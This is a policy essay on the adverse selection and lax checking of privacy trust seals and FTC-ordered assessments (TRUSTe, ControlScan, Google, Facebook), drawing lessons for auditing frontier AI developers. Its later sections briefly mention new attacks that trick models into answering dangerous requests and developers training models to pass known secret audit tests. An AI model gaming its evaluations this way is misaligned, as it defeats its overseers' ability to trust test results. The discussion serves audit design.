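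Edelman considered several other explanations for the TRUSTe result. Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to have a seal, and commercial sites might differ from the rest. The result holds when his regressions control for a site's traffic and for whether its address ends in .com, .org or something else. A more serious possibility is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The result was weaker but still statistically significant. By a rough calculation from his coefficients, a TRUSTe member in this group was about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as a similar site without the seal. That is probably a fairer estimate than the headline figure of "more than twice".

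TRUSTe said it had listed FunWebProducts by mistake and never certified it, an error that could also affect the count of untrustworthy members. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman names six nearly identical sites that apparently appeared on the same list. If all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy members and none had a seal, TRUSTe would have had 43 untrustworthy members out of 917, or 4.7%, still almost double the share among other sites.

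Some genuine TRUSTe members had practices that are hard to defend. Maxmoolah, which TRUSTe certified for at least thirteen months, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a long series of partners' offers, and a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah had since left the program, but Edelman answered that the company's practices had been bad all along.

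### The change from 1998 to 2006

Edelman expected a certifier's membership to become less trustworthy over time, because dubious companies gain nothing from a seal until visitors trust it. Using archived lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, 1.7% among 1,527 members in August 2000 and 3.4% among 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all TRUSTe members, while the 5.4% figure covers only members among the most popular sites.

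The zero for 1998 means little because there were so few members. The later doubling, from about 26 untrustworthy sites to about 53 in lists of similar size, is better evidence for the theory but does not establish it. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and applied recent ones to the old lists, which assumes that each site's trustworthiness did not change. Bad sites that had closed by 2006 might also not have been rated as bad, which would make the older lists look better than they were.

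### BBBOnLine's members

BBBOnLine had three dozen rules about privacy policies and site practices, and it required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, so its seal should have raised a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy from 39 to 1 to about 95 to 1.

That comparison rests on very few sites. At the average rate, about seven of BBBOnLine's members would have been untrustworthy, so its apparent advantage is a difference of four sites. The advantage is not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. For complex sites, the published coefficient is negative, though also not significant, which conflicts with his statement that the positive result holds there too. The data show clear adverse selection at TRUSTe but not at BBBOnLine. They do not show that a stricter certifier attracted better companies than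 average.

### Was it a fair test of a privacy seal?

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. The second complaint does not explain the gap between TRUSTe's members and other sites, because such errors would raise the failure rate for both groups unless they fell mainly on members. Edelman's analysis of complex sites was meant to address that possibility.

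The complaint about privacy is stronger. Neither seal limited how many emails a member could send or prohibited spyware in its downloads, so a TRUSTe member could send its users hundreds of messages a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's defence is that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. This has some support. In a study cited in *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024), more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier approved of a company's business practices. So Edelman's result is good evidence that the seal misled visitors, but weaker evidence that members broke their privacy promises.

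Edelman also disclosed a conflict of interest. He was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which offered consumers another way to decide which sites to trust. The same automated tests covered sites with and without seals, so it would have been hard to bias them against TRUSTe's members in particular, but SiteAdvisor still chose what to count as untrustworthy.

Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon looked at privacy directly, scoring 200 sites by hand. They found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Caslon Analytics' *Privacy guide* quotes their conclusion that sites with seals "were actually more likely to intrude on privacy". This answers part of TRUSTe's objection, although a company's practices can differ from what its policy allows.

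Sunder, Maier and Jamal took a more favourable view of seals in *Privacy in E-Commerce*. According to Edelman, they studied 34 well-known sites that had seals in 2001 and found that the seals mostly delivered what they promised. The two results are compatible, since a sample of well-known sites would miss most of the obscure ones that worried Edelman. *Enforced Standards Versus Evolution by General Acceptance*, by the same researchers, reports that a small number of sites in both the United States and Britain spammed customers against their wishes.

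In an article for the Cato Institute, Jamal, Maier and Sunder also argue that the market rewarded higher standards, because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine demanded more privacy disclosure than CPA WebTrust and had far more clients. But they compared only the written requirements, and a company can easily accept a demanding standard if nobody checks whether it complies. WebTrust's accountants audited its members every quarter, while TRUSTe, by Edelman's account, relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

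Two later studies found certified sites about as good as others. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) examined short codes that tell a web browser how a site uses cookies, the small files that can track visitors. Of 33,139 sites with such codes, 34% had errors in them, and the rate among TRUSTe's members was about the same. Many of the errors stopped Internet Explorer from blocking a site's cookies. This was a narrow test of privacy practice, and the seal did not help a visitor tell whether a site's codes had errors.

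The other study concerned security seals, whose sellers scan a site for weaknesses. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues paired 2,238 sites that had a seal with 2,238 that had none. The sites in each pair were in the same category and had similar traffic, a closer match than Edelman's controls. They looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice and found significant differences in only three, one favouring the sites with seals and two favouring those without. For example, 6.4% of the sites with seals protected their forms against forged requests, compared with 11.9% of the others.

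There is little evidence that companies with website seals were better than those without. The evidence that they were worse comes mainly from the TRUSTe program and from LaRose and Rifon's small sample. Later studies suggest that having a seal was more often unrelated to how good a company was.

None of these studies can separate selection from the effect of having a seal. Bad companies may have been keener to apply, but a company might also become careless once a seal has reassured its visitors. Telling these apart would require observing the same companies before and after certification. Visitors face the same risk either way, but the difference matters to whoever designs a scheme, because a harder entrance test would keep bad applicants out without stopping members from getting worse later.

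### Why a high price is not enough

A test can separate good companies from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to pass. A high fee does not separate them, because a bad company may be able to pay it as easily as a good one, or more easily if it makes extra money by selling data.

As a comparison, Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* that search engines' advertisements tended to lead to less safe sites than their ordinary results did. This contradicts Bill Gross, founder of the search advertising company Overture, who reportedly said that the best way to clean up search results was "to use money as a filter". In Edelman's data from January 2006, 5.9% of Google's advertisements led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 3.0% of its ordinary results for the same searches. The gaps were larger at the other four search engines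 he tested. Google ranked ordinary results partly by how many other sites linked to them, and such links are harder for bad sites to get than advertising space.

Strict testing seems to do more than price to make a certificate informative. *sec-certs* (2023) examines products certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. For most types of requirement, products certified to more rigorous levels had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Rigorous testing may have discouraged weak products, or it may have led companies to fix them. Either way, the certificate was informative about security, even though the companies paid the testing laboratories. Having companies pay for their own audits may therefore be less damaging when the test is demanding and specific.

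### Why a worthless seal can survive

TRUSTe kept going for years, although the standard argument about reputation implies that a worthless seal would eventually lose its clients. In a 2006 draft of his article, Edelman offers two models of how such a seal can survive.

Visitors may be slow to learn that a certifier has lowered its standard. Suppose the quality of websites is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and visitors trust a seal as long as they believe that every member scores at least 0.5. A new certifier accepts only sites above 0.8, a fifth of the market. A year later it lowers the cut-off to 0.4 and triples its income. If visitors update their estimate of the cut-off each year by giving 80% weight to their previous estimate and 20% to the true value, it falls from 0.8 to 0.72, then to about 0.66, and stays above 0.5 for six years. A cut-off of 0.5 would have kept the seal credible forever,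 with half the market as clients. Going below 0.5 is more profitable only if the certifier cares little about the distant future, or if visitors learn even more slowly.

In this example the members are still better on average than other sites, because the certifier accepts the best 60%. A low bar makes a seal weak, but the seal becomes bad news only if enough good sites also stay out. Edelman's other model explains why they might. Some visitors, often new to the web, believe in the seal, and the rest ignore it. A company gains from a seal if:

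visitors × share who believe in the seal × increase in their chance of buying × profit per sale > cost of the seal

Suppose a little-known photo site has 100,000 visitors a year, 40% of whom believe in the seal. If the seal raises those visitors' chance of buying by one percentage point and each sale brings in $20, it is worth $8,000 a year to the site. For a famous competitor with the same traffic, the seal might raise the chance by only a tenth of a point and be worth $800. If the seal costs $5,000, only the little-known site buys one. A trustworthy company with complex operations and expensive lawyers may also go without a seal because proving that it complies costs too much.

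TRUSTe's own figures on client sales fit this account. The company told Silicon Valley Watcher, in *TRUSTe the complexity of privacy protection on the web*, that clients could expect 8% to 29% more sales, with the larger gains going to sites that were not well known. This was a sales pitch, but TRUSTe offered a free trial in which companies could test the claim.

Research on whether users trust seals is mixed. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. An experiment in Singapore, summarised by HKUST (2010), offered students different privacy assurances and small payments for personal information. A privacy statement and money made them disclose more, but the summary reports no such effect for seals. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that those who doubted a seal or its certifier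 felt less protected and trusted the company less. A discredited seal can therefore harm the company displaying it, but only among people who know enough to doubt the seal. Other users may be worse off than if there were no seal. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) quotes a warning that misplaced trust may lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would.

A seal can also survive without convincing any visitors. According to Edelman, the large companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening, and could keep supporting it for that reason. Frontier AI developers would have a similar motive to support a lenient certifier if its certificates helped persuade governments that stricter laws were unnecessary.

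### A handful of developers

Edelman's method requires thousands of companies, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. If three of five obtain a certificate, both groups are too small to calculate a meaningful failure rate. Adverse selection could still occur, but it would appear in the details of each audit.

A developer could choose a lenient auditor, or one that specialises in what the developer already does well. For example, a company might test its models well for deceptive behaviour but protect them poorly against theft. If it hires an auditor that tests only for deception, the auditor can honestly report good results. A customer who sees only the word "audited" may then assume that the models are also secure.

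A developer could also narrow the scope of an audit, for instance by leaving out models that it uses only internally. TRUSTe's narrow scope excluded complaints about software. In a dispute before 2006, software from RealNetworks, a TRUSTe member, had collected information about users. A comment under TRUSTe's 2006 reply quotes its chief executive at the time of the dispute, who said that the problem "occurred outside the scope of the current TRUSTe program" because it did not involve data collection on the company's website. RealNetworks was still a member, and few visitors could have known what the seal covered.

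Some careful developers may refuse a voluntary audit. Giving auditors deep access exposes trade secrets, and a company with a strong reputation, like the famous photo site, may gain little from a certificate. A missing certificate would then be weak evidence of poor safety.

Developers may not want an accurate test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) uses a mathematical model and laboratory experiments to study two competing sellers. In the model, if the sellers have the same quality and are certified accurately, buyers value them equally and competition removes their profits. An unreliable test sometimes gives them different results, so they look different to buyers and can earn a profit. Real AI developers differ in far more than their certificates, so the effect may be small. Still, two rivals could both prefer a vague standard even if neither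 bribes or pressures anyone.

A law that made audits compulsory would remove one form of selection, because developers could no longer choose whether to be audited. But it would not by itself make the certificate informative. If every developer must have a certificate and gets one, P(S | T) and P(S | not T) are both 1, so seeing one does not change an outsider's odds. Outsiders would learn something only from refusals or from differences between the reports.

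If the law required audits, developers could still choose the auditor and scope. That choice might matter more than under a voluntary scheme, because weak developers that would have avoided an audit would now look for the easiest one. To prevent this, the law would have to set a minimum scope and have someone other than the developer assign the auditor. If developers keep the choice, picking a strict auditor could signal quality, but only if outsiders know which auditors are strict.

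## What certifiers checked, and how often

A certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and when. If a photo-sharing company promises to erase pictures, a certifier could confirm that the privacy policy says this, ask the company whether it keeps the promise, or test whether the pictures are erased.

By reading the policy, a certifier can find only a missing or inadequate promise. Asking the company can also reveal a broken promise, if the person who answers knows about it and admits it. Testing the company's conduct can reveal a problem that nobody there has noticed, such as a backup that an engineer set up years ago and forgot. This check also takes the most work. Someone can read a policy in an hour, while the deletion test takes at least a month and requires access to the company's servers.

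A certifier's findings can become outdated if the company later changes, so how often the certifier checks matters as well as what it checks. Regulators brought cases against two privacy certifiers, ControlScan and TRUSTe, over what they had checked and how often.

### ControlScan's seals

ControlScan began offering privacy and security seals to online businesses in about October 2005. Visitors who clicked on a seal saw a window describing ControlScan's review of the site. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) alleges that in many cases ControlScan had done little or nothing to verify how these businesses protected their customers' data.

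| Seal | What visitors saw | What ControlScan did, by the FTC's account | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Personal information is safe with this site | Verified the business's address, ownership and domain registration | None |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan has reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | Confirmed that the site had posted a privacy policy | None |
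| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan reviews members' privacy policies, and this site is working towards Privacy Protected | Gave the seal to sites that had not posted a privacy policy | None |
| Verified Secure | A padlock, and the word "verified" beside the current date | Scanned the site for security weaknesses | Weekly scan |
| Registered Member | The site is working towards the payment card industry's security standard | Gave the seal to sites where a scan had found a severe or potentially severe weakness | Weekly scan, but no duty to fix anything |

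For the Privacy Protected seal, ControlScan checked only a site's privacy policy but told visitors that it had also reviewed the site's practices. In about July 2007, it introduced the Privacy Reviewed seal for applicants that did not qualify for Privacy Protected because they had no privacy policy. ControlScan still told visitors to these sites that it had reviewed a privacy policy.

Applicants that failed to earn one ControlScan seal could still get the other, so a ControlScan seal was very weak evidence that a site had passed anything. Both seals had a shield on them, and few visitors could have known that one went to companies that had failed.

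ControlScan also put the current date on every seal, although it reviewed no site daily. This was the FTC's only charge against the Verified Secure seal, which was backed by a weekly test. A date six days later than the last test may not mislead anyone much, but a seal with no later checks could show the current date years after its only review.

ControlScan settled in February 2010 without admitting a violation. It had to tell the sites to take the seals down. The settlement also included a $750,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. Its founder, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement.

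### TRUSTe's missed reviews

TRUSTe's procedure, which included interviews, scans and manual tests, was more thorough than ControlScan's, and TRUSTe promised to repeat it. Under its published requirements, members of at least seven programs had to seek recertification every year, including those for children's sites, mobile apps and the US-EU Safe Harbor. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the yearly review was meant to catch outdated or misplaced seals and changes such as a new owner, a switch to advertising or new cookies for targeting advertisements.

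The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The companies kept their seals, and a visitor who clicked on one reached a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the seal and gave its validity date, even if TRUSTe had not done that year's review.

TRUSTe (2014) replied that it had missed these reviews only for clients with multi-year agreements, and that they made up less than 10% of its scheduled reviews. The percentage is plausible, since Edelman counted 1,554 members in January 2006 and a program of that size would owe nearly 11,000 reviews over seven years. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, wrote in a blog post quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* that over 90% of multi-year clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year. He expressed regret but described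 the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*.

For visitors to the affected sites, however, the share of all reviews that TRUSTe missed understates the lapse. Under a two-year contract, TRUSTe skipped one of the two reviews it had promised. Babel also wrote that TRUSTe reviewed these clients when their agreements came up for renewal, so a client that changed its data practices just after signing could go almost two years without a review.

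The FTC did not allege that members had misused data during the missed years. It also did not name the affected sites or estimate how many people had used them, an omission the Center for Digital Democracy criticized in *Consumer, Privacy, Child Health Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Settlement*. The case is therefore evidence that TRUSTe broke its promise, but outsiders can't tell what harm followed.

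The FTC's other charge concerned a sentence that TRUSTe required in its members' privacy policies until July 2008, which described TRUSTe as an "independent, non-profit organization". TRUSTe told its clients when it became a for-profit company, but some of them left the old wording in place until the fall of 2013, and TRUSTe recertified them anyway. TRUSTe had written the sentence, so a reviewer only had to look for it in the policy. Ohlhausen (2014), one of the five FTC commissioners, wrote in *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* that TRUSTe would typically ask these clients to correct the sentence but did not insist. A better test would not have helped, because TRUSTe already knew about the error when it recertified them.

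### Is a certifier liable for its client's false statement?

All the commissioners supported the charge over missed reviews, but they disagreed about the one over the non-profit sentence. The majority argued that TRUSTe had given its clients the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine covers a company that never deals with consumers itself but supplies deceptive material to businesses that do. In an earlier case that both sides discussed, a court held a publisher directly liable for selling prints with forged Salvador Dalí signatures to shops that resold them to the public.

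Ohlhausen replied that the doctrine requires the supplier itself to make a false statement. The signatures were already forged when the publisher sold the prints, whereas TRUSTe's sentence was true when its clients received it, and TRUSTe told them when that changed. In her view, TRUSTe had at most aided and abetted its clients. To prove that, the FTC would have to show that a client had itself done wrong, and that TRUSTe knew about it and substantially helped. She said the distinction mattered because a 1994 Supreme Court decision may bar the FTC from bringing aiding and abetting cases.

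The majority argued in its Federal Register statement (2014) that TRUSTe itself did wrong by recertifying policies that contained a false sentence, when it could have withheld the certificate until the client corrected it. This is persuasive as a view of what certificates are for, since few people would want a certificate that can cover a statement the certifier knows to be false. It is uncertain whether the argument is legally sound, because TRUSTe settled and no court ruled on the question.

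An AI auditor could end up in the same position. Suppose a developer wrongly says in its safety report that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the auditor knowingly certifies the error. Under the majority's reasoning, the auditor would be liable. Under Ohlhausen's, the FTC might be unable to act unless the auditor had also said something false. Regulators have a stronger case when a certifier breaks a published promise about its own procedure, as TRUSTe did with its annual reviews. That is a good reason to make auditors publish what they check and how often.

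### A payment of $200,000

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015 required TRUSTe to pay the US Treasury $200,000 as disgorgement (giving up money gained from the conduct). TRUSTe also had to report under oath every year for ten years on its children's program, including how many new seals it awarded and how it assessed new and existing members. It had to keep records of assessments, complaints and disciplinary actions in that program for ten years. According to the FTC, these duties went beyond what the COPPA rule required of safe harbor programs. The order, which lasts until at least 2035, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how, or how often, it reviews companies. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

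The Center for Digital Democracy, filing on behalf of six other groups, called these sanctions far too lenient and wanted the FTC to publish every safe harbor program's reports. It pointed out that individual companies had paid as much as $1 million for breaking COPPA. That comparison is not quite fair, because the FTC had charged TRUSTe with deception under Section 5, where a first offence does not ordinarily carry a civil penalty. The FTC said a later breach of the order could cost up to $16,000 per violation.

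Still, the groups were right that the payment was small. The $200,000 comes to less than $200 for each of the more than 1,000 missed reviews, and TRUSTe had charged some members thousands of dollars a year. If a proper review cost more than $200 in staff time, TRUSTe saved money by skipping it, even after paying the FTC. The new reports also covered only the children's program, although TRUSTe had made the same promise in at least six other programs.

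### New York's case over children's websites

Two years later, a second case concerned the children's program. Since 2013, COPPA's definition of personal information has covered data that trackers collect on children's sites. Trackers are code, often from advertisers or social networks, that follows users across the web. A site's managers may not know about all the trackers on it, so a certifier cannot rely on what the managers say. TRUSTe offered its clients an electronic scan to find trackers.

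The office of New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, began investigating TRUSTe in August 2015 after finding illegal tracking on the websites of two companies that had used TRUSTe's program, the toy maker Hasbro and the gaming company Roblox. According to Stein's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program*, the attorney general claimed that TRUSTe's scans for trackers had left out most or all of the children's pages on clients' websites and that TRUSTe had failed to give clients the relevant results. When a scan did find trackers, TRUSTe accepted the client's assurance that they were legal without verifying it.

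The Center for Digital Democracy and Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Comment and Request for Investigation* (2017) quotes more from the settlement document. TRUSTe presented its reports to clients as comprehensive lists of the trackers it had detected. It certified some sites despite having information that third parties were illegally collecting children's data on them. It also failed to complete Roblox's annual review on time. TRUSTe therefore tested what sites did, and on some sites it found the problem, but it still relied on the client's word when deciding whether to certify.

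TRUSTe's general counsel, Hilary Wandall, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that clients had given incomplete accounts of the tracking, either deliberately or because they did not know about it. Her explanation of what went wrong is also a strong argument for testing, because even an honest client cannot report a tracker it has never noticed. Wandall also said that TRUSTe scanned websites in 2013 but had no formal process for doing so. The program had only 32 customers, according to the law firm Hunton, so the number of sites was probably not the main difficulty.

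The public evidence that TRUSTe also broke its promise to the FTC is thin. The two advocacy groups thought the facts strongly suggested that it had, noting that New York conducted its investigation while the FTC's order was in force, and they asked the FTC to suspend the program while it investigated. But a breach would depend on when TRUSTe carried out the faulty reviews. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* quotes a post in which Babel said that New York had focused on the period before March 2015, and the IAPP places the two companies' certifications in 2013 and 2014. Wandall still overstated the difference between the two cases when she called their issues "totally different", since the FTC had also complained about late annual reviews.

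TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to change its procedure. Employees with relevant expertise would scan a substantial portion of each site and tell the client about every tracker they found. The client would have to explain what data each third party collected and how it used the data. TRUSTe would then decide for itself whether the collection and use were legal, with the help of a database of known trackers. Clients still supply much of the evidence, but TRUSTe can compare it with the scan and with what it knows about the same tracker from other sites.

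Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart, which were not in TRUSTe's program, paid a total of $835,000 over tracking on their children's sites, while Hasbro, a member, paid nothing. If its membership was the reason, TRUSTe's certificate protected Hasbro from a penalty even though TRUSTe had not properly checked for the illegal tracking.

### A test of certified children's apps

These cases concern the certifiers' procedures and provide little evidence on whether certified products behaved better than others. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) measured this for Android apps in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* They tested 5,855 of the most popular free apps in Designed for Families, a Google program that requires all its developers to agree to comply with COPPA.

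The researchers modified the Android operating system to record each time an app read protected data, such as the phone's location. They also captured what each app sent over the internet, including most encrypted traffic, and searched it for details of the test phone, such as its serial number, email address and coordinates. A program called the Monkey used each app for ten minutes, tapping and swiping at random. Random taps cannot give the parental consent that COPPA generally requires, so any app that sent personal data did so without that consent.

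About 57% of the apps potentially violated COPPA. To find out whether certified apps did better, the researchers looked for members of the seven FTC-approved safe harbor programs. Only two programs published lists, so the researchers searched the web for seals, verification pages and mentions in privacy policies. They found 237 certified apps.

| What the app did | Certified apps | All apps tested |
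|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent the owner's email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Collected the Wi-Fi router's address or name | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent identifiers to services whose terms bar children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent personal data without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

Certified apps did somewhat better than other apps on encryption, about the same on GPS coordinates and email addresses, and worse on the other measures. Reyes and colleagues concluded that certified apps were not appreciably better and might be worse.

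The suggestion that certified apps were worse depends heavily on one certifier, TRUSTe. It had certified 24 of the 237 apps, and 10 of those sent location or contact details. Of the 213 apps certified by the other six programs, 14 (6.6%) did so, which is close enough to 4.8% that the difference could be chance. TRUSTe's 24 apps also came from only seven companies, so a few careless developers could account for its poor result. It is safer to conclude that certification made no visible difference to how apps handled children's data.

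The researchers call these violations "potential" because COPPA has exemptions, such as for identifiers an app needs to operate, and an outside test cannot always show what the recipient does with the data. The totals are also too low because the test missed some violations. On 401 apps that a person also tested, the Monkey failed to reach 39% of the screens the person found. There is no obvious reason, though, why the test would miss more violations in uncertified apps than in certified ones.

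A more serious limit is that the test could not establish when an app's problems began. A certifier might have examined the app before the developer added a tracker in an update. An app's behavior can also change without an update. Some advertising software chooses, while the app is running, which companies receive a user's data, and Reyes and colleagues suspect that most developers cannot name all the recipients.

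The researchers ran about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones. At that rate, testing all 237 certified apps would take less than six hours. Most of the work was in building the system. A certifier that had a similar one could have tested every certified app weekly with little further effort, but the safe harbor programs had to review their members only once a year.

### Testing whether a developer follows its safety policy

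Suppose a frontier AI developer promises that nobody, including its own staff, will use a new model until a safety team has tested whether it can help with biological weapons and signed off. An auditor can read the published policy, judge whether it is clear and sensible, and ask the head of safety to confirm in writing that the company follows it. Neither step would reveal that the company's engineers had been using a model for three weeks before anyone tested it.

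To test conduct, the auditor would use the company's computer records to list every model version that ran in the past year, then compare the date each version was first used with the date of its sign-off. A missing or late sign-off would mean the company had broken its policy. The auditor would then repeat some of the safety team's tests on a few versions, since a sign-off does not prove that the tests were any good.

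The auditor should not let the developer pick the versions to test, because the selection could have gaps as serious as the children's pages missing from TRUSTe's scans. If a version fails a test and the developer blames a measurement error, the auditor should repeat the measurement before accepting the explanation.

A developer's assurances are also less reliable about a model's behaviour than about most privacy questions. An engineer at the photo company can check whether the pictures are in the backup, but nobody at an AI developer can look up how a model will answer every possible request. Even a sincere statement that the model is safe can therefore be no more reliable than the tests behind it.

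### When a finding should expire

Suppose an auditor finds on March 3 that a model refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous requests. Users have complained that it also refuses harmless chemistry questions, so on March 10 the developer releases a retrained version. Retraining changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, and its answers to dangerous and harmless requests depend on many of the same numbers. The new version might still refuse 98 of the dangerous requests, or it might refuse only 80. Nobody knows without a new test, because the auditor tested only the version it replaced.

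The developer could also make the finding obsolete without retraining the model, for example by loosening a filter that blocks dangerous answers or by letting the model browse the web. Even if the developer changes nothing, the 98 refusals may no longer mean much if an outsider publishes a new way to trick the model into answering.

Annual reviews are too slow for AI models that are updated often. A change made at a random time between reviews goes unexamined for half the interval on average, which is six months with annual reviews and a year under TRUSTe's two-year contracts. If a developer updates a model every month and has it audited once a year, the audited version is current for only about one month of the year.

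The privacy cases and the speed of model updates support the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to let findings expire. Each finding should state its expiry conditions, and certain events should trigger a new review. TRUSTe had a list of such events, including a new owner or a new use of data, but it waited for the next scheduled review to look for them. For an AI developer, the list might include retraining, weaker safeguards, new tools, a wider release, a serious accident or a newly published attack. A finding should also have a final expiry date, in case something changes and nobody reports it.

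If audit findings expired unless the auditor renewed them, developers would also press auditors to do reviews on time, because they would lose their certificates if a review was missed. When TRUSTe missed a review, its members kept their seals, so neither side had much reason to complain.

The auditor would need to know about each change, but a developer might describe a large one as minor or split it into several small ones. An automatic record of every version in use would help, especially if the auditor judged the total change since the last full test. If every update required a full audit, the few hundred people who evaluate frontier AI could not do them all, and a developer might delay an urgent security fix to avoid losing its certificate. A small update could instead trigger a set of automatic tests, much like the Monkey's ten-minute runs, with a full review only for a new model or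 a major new use. The auditor would have to keep some of those tests secret and replace them regularly, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to pass.

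## Reviews ordered by the Federal Trade Commission at Google and Facebook

An auditor of a frontier AI developer would work inside a very large technology company, on confidential systems that change constantly. No website seal involved anything similar, and the closest parallel in privacy is the reviews that the FTC ordered at Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. Both companies were legally required to obtain the reviews and could not leave if they disliked the results. Both hired large accounting firms. Yet in 2017 one of these reviews found Facebook's privacy controls effective, more than a year after Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data.

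### What the orders required

The Google case began with Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in February 2010. Google filled it with information from Gmail accounts, including people's email contacts, which made some private information public. The FTC alleged that Google had told people signing up for Gmail that it would use their information only to provide email.

The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) describes the order's requirement that Google run a "comprehensive privacy program". Google had to put employees in charge of the program, identify foreseeable risks, adopt and test controls against them, choose capable service providers and adjust the program as the business changed. The first review was due within 180 days, and later ones every two years. In each review, the assessor had to certify that the program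 met the order's requirements and that its controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

The FTC's order against Facebook followed the same model. Facebook chose the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy, and an FTC official could reject the choice. Facebook had to send the first report to the agency but could keep later ones on file unless the FTC asked for them.

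The assessors worked for the companies under review. Ernst & Young's *Independent Assessor's Report on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022), which covers the two years to April 2018, opens with a letter to Google's own director of privacy law. When FTC staff asked about the scope of a Facebook assessment, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook was to forward it.

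Neither order required anyone to publish the reports. The public has redacted copies, many of which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, obtained through freedom of information requests. In reply to one request about Google, the FTC (2018) found 58 pages and withheld parts of them, saying the law prohibited it from disclosing confidential commercial information.

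The standard was loose because the company chose its own controls, which had to be "appropriate" to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. There was a case for this flexibility, since detailed rules written in 2011 would have been out of date long before the order expired in 2031. It is harder to defend the requirement that each Facebook assessment "certify that the privacy controls are operating with sufficient effectiveness". Taken literally, this left no room for a negative report, because an assessor who found the controls inadequate could not certify them.

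The FTC promised the public more than this. When it announced the Google settlement, it spoke of "regular, independent privacy audits", and the FTC (2012) also called the reviews audits in a letter to a member of the public who wanted Facebook fined. James Kohm, who worked in the agency's enforcement division, said the FTC did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". He predicted that a review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

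### Testing a control and taking management's word

The accountants carried out attestations, in which a company's management makes a set of statements about the company, known as assertions, and an accountant gives an opinion on them.

Suppose the photo-sharing company asserts that it has a procedure for deletion requests. If the assessor takes a manager's word that the staff follow it, the report relies on management's assertion. A more careful assessor would pick 25 requests and check that an engineer had signed a form for each. The company could pass even this test while the pictures were still in the backup, because its assertion covered only the procedure. To find the pictures, the assessor would have to search the backup, which was not on the list.

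The released reports were worded broadly enough to cover all these possibilities. Google's assessor wrote that it had "independently tested each Google privacy control listed in the Management Assertion", using "inquiry, observation, inspection, and/or examination procedures". In accounting, an inquiry can be an interview in which an employee confirms what management has already said. The assessor's opinion on Google's controls was "based upon the Google Privacy Program set forth in" Google's own assertion. Facebook also set the standard for its own review. According to its report, "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria (assertions)".

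So the assessor might accept weak evidence that a control works, or the company's list of controls might not address the real problem. Better testing would fix only the first of these failures.

### Hoofnagle's and Gray's criticism

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, warned in a 2016 article that people were mistaking these assessments for audits. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, the largest platforms are so rich that ordinary fines do not matter to them, so consumer protection agencies rely on monitoring. If he is right, a weak assessment does more damage at Google than at a small company that a fine would deter. Hoofnagle also asked how Google's 2012 report, 22 pages long in its redacted form, could account for everything the company did with data across its many products. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*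 likewise distinguishes an audit, which uses criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment, which certifies compliance with a standard that the company itself has set. PwC appeared to concede this to the New York Times.

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the released reports in more detail in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). She reduces the Google assessment to seven points: Google had a written privacy program, employees to run it, a process for assessing risks, procedures to address them, monitoring, contracts with capable third parties, and a practice of adjusting the program when the business changed. The assessor's evidence included a published privacy policy, training for some employees, privacy settings for users and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose. A company of Google's size would be unlikely to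 fail an assessment of this kind.

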